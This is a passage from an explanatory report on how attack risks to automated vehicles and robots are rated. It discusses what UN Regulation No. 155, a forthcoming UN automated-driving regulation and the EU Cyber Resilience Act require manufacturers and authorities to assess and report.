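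Each method depends on judgement, but some judgements are easier for others to check. A reader can dispute a limit of 0.9 metres on physical grounds because it is half the width of the simulated lane, whereas a weight of 0.4 for stealth would have no physical meaning. The published components matter most for attacks that share the top rating or lie near the limit for action. If an attack is clearly minor on every indicator, a low rating alone leaves out little that anyone would use.

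### What current rules ask manufacturers to report

The main rules for cars allow any of these methods. UN Regulation No. 155, in the version published in the Official Journal of the European Union in January 2025, requires manufacturers to have processes for assessing, categorising and treating risks, but its provisions on these processes don't prescribe a formula or a scale. Manufacturers must document the risk assessment, the test results and the countermeasures, and after approval they must report the results of their monitoring to the authority at least once a year.

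The regulation assumes that someone has ranked the risks, because the authority tests a sample of the security measures and has to focus on risks that the assessment rated high. A rating that is too low can therefore make the authority less likely to test the corresponding measure. The authority must also refuse approval if the risk assessment isn't exhaustive or the countermeasures aren't proportionate, and it can hardly judge proportionality from a risk value alone.

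Authorities also have to explain their own methods. Before an authority grants an approval under new criteria, it must upload them to a shared database in enough detail to show the minimum performance it expects. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment.

A separate UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) says manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, prove that their virtual tests are credible, and report on performance after sale. A meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, says the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument that the system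 is safe) and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A risk value could summarise part of the safety case, but the manufacturer would still need the evidence behind it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which can include industrial robots, but not cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu lists the final report's contents as a full description, the severity, the impact and the remedy, with no separate item for attacker effort. It's unclear whether using a sticker to fool a robot's camera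 would count as exploiting a flaw in the product. If it does, these reports could provide some of the missing data on how often such attacks happen.
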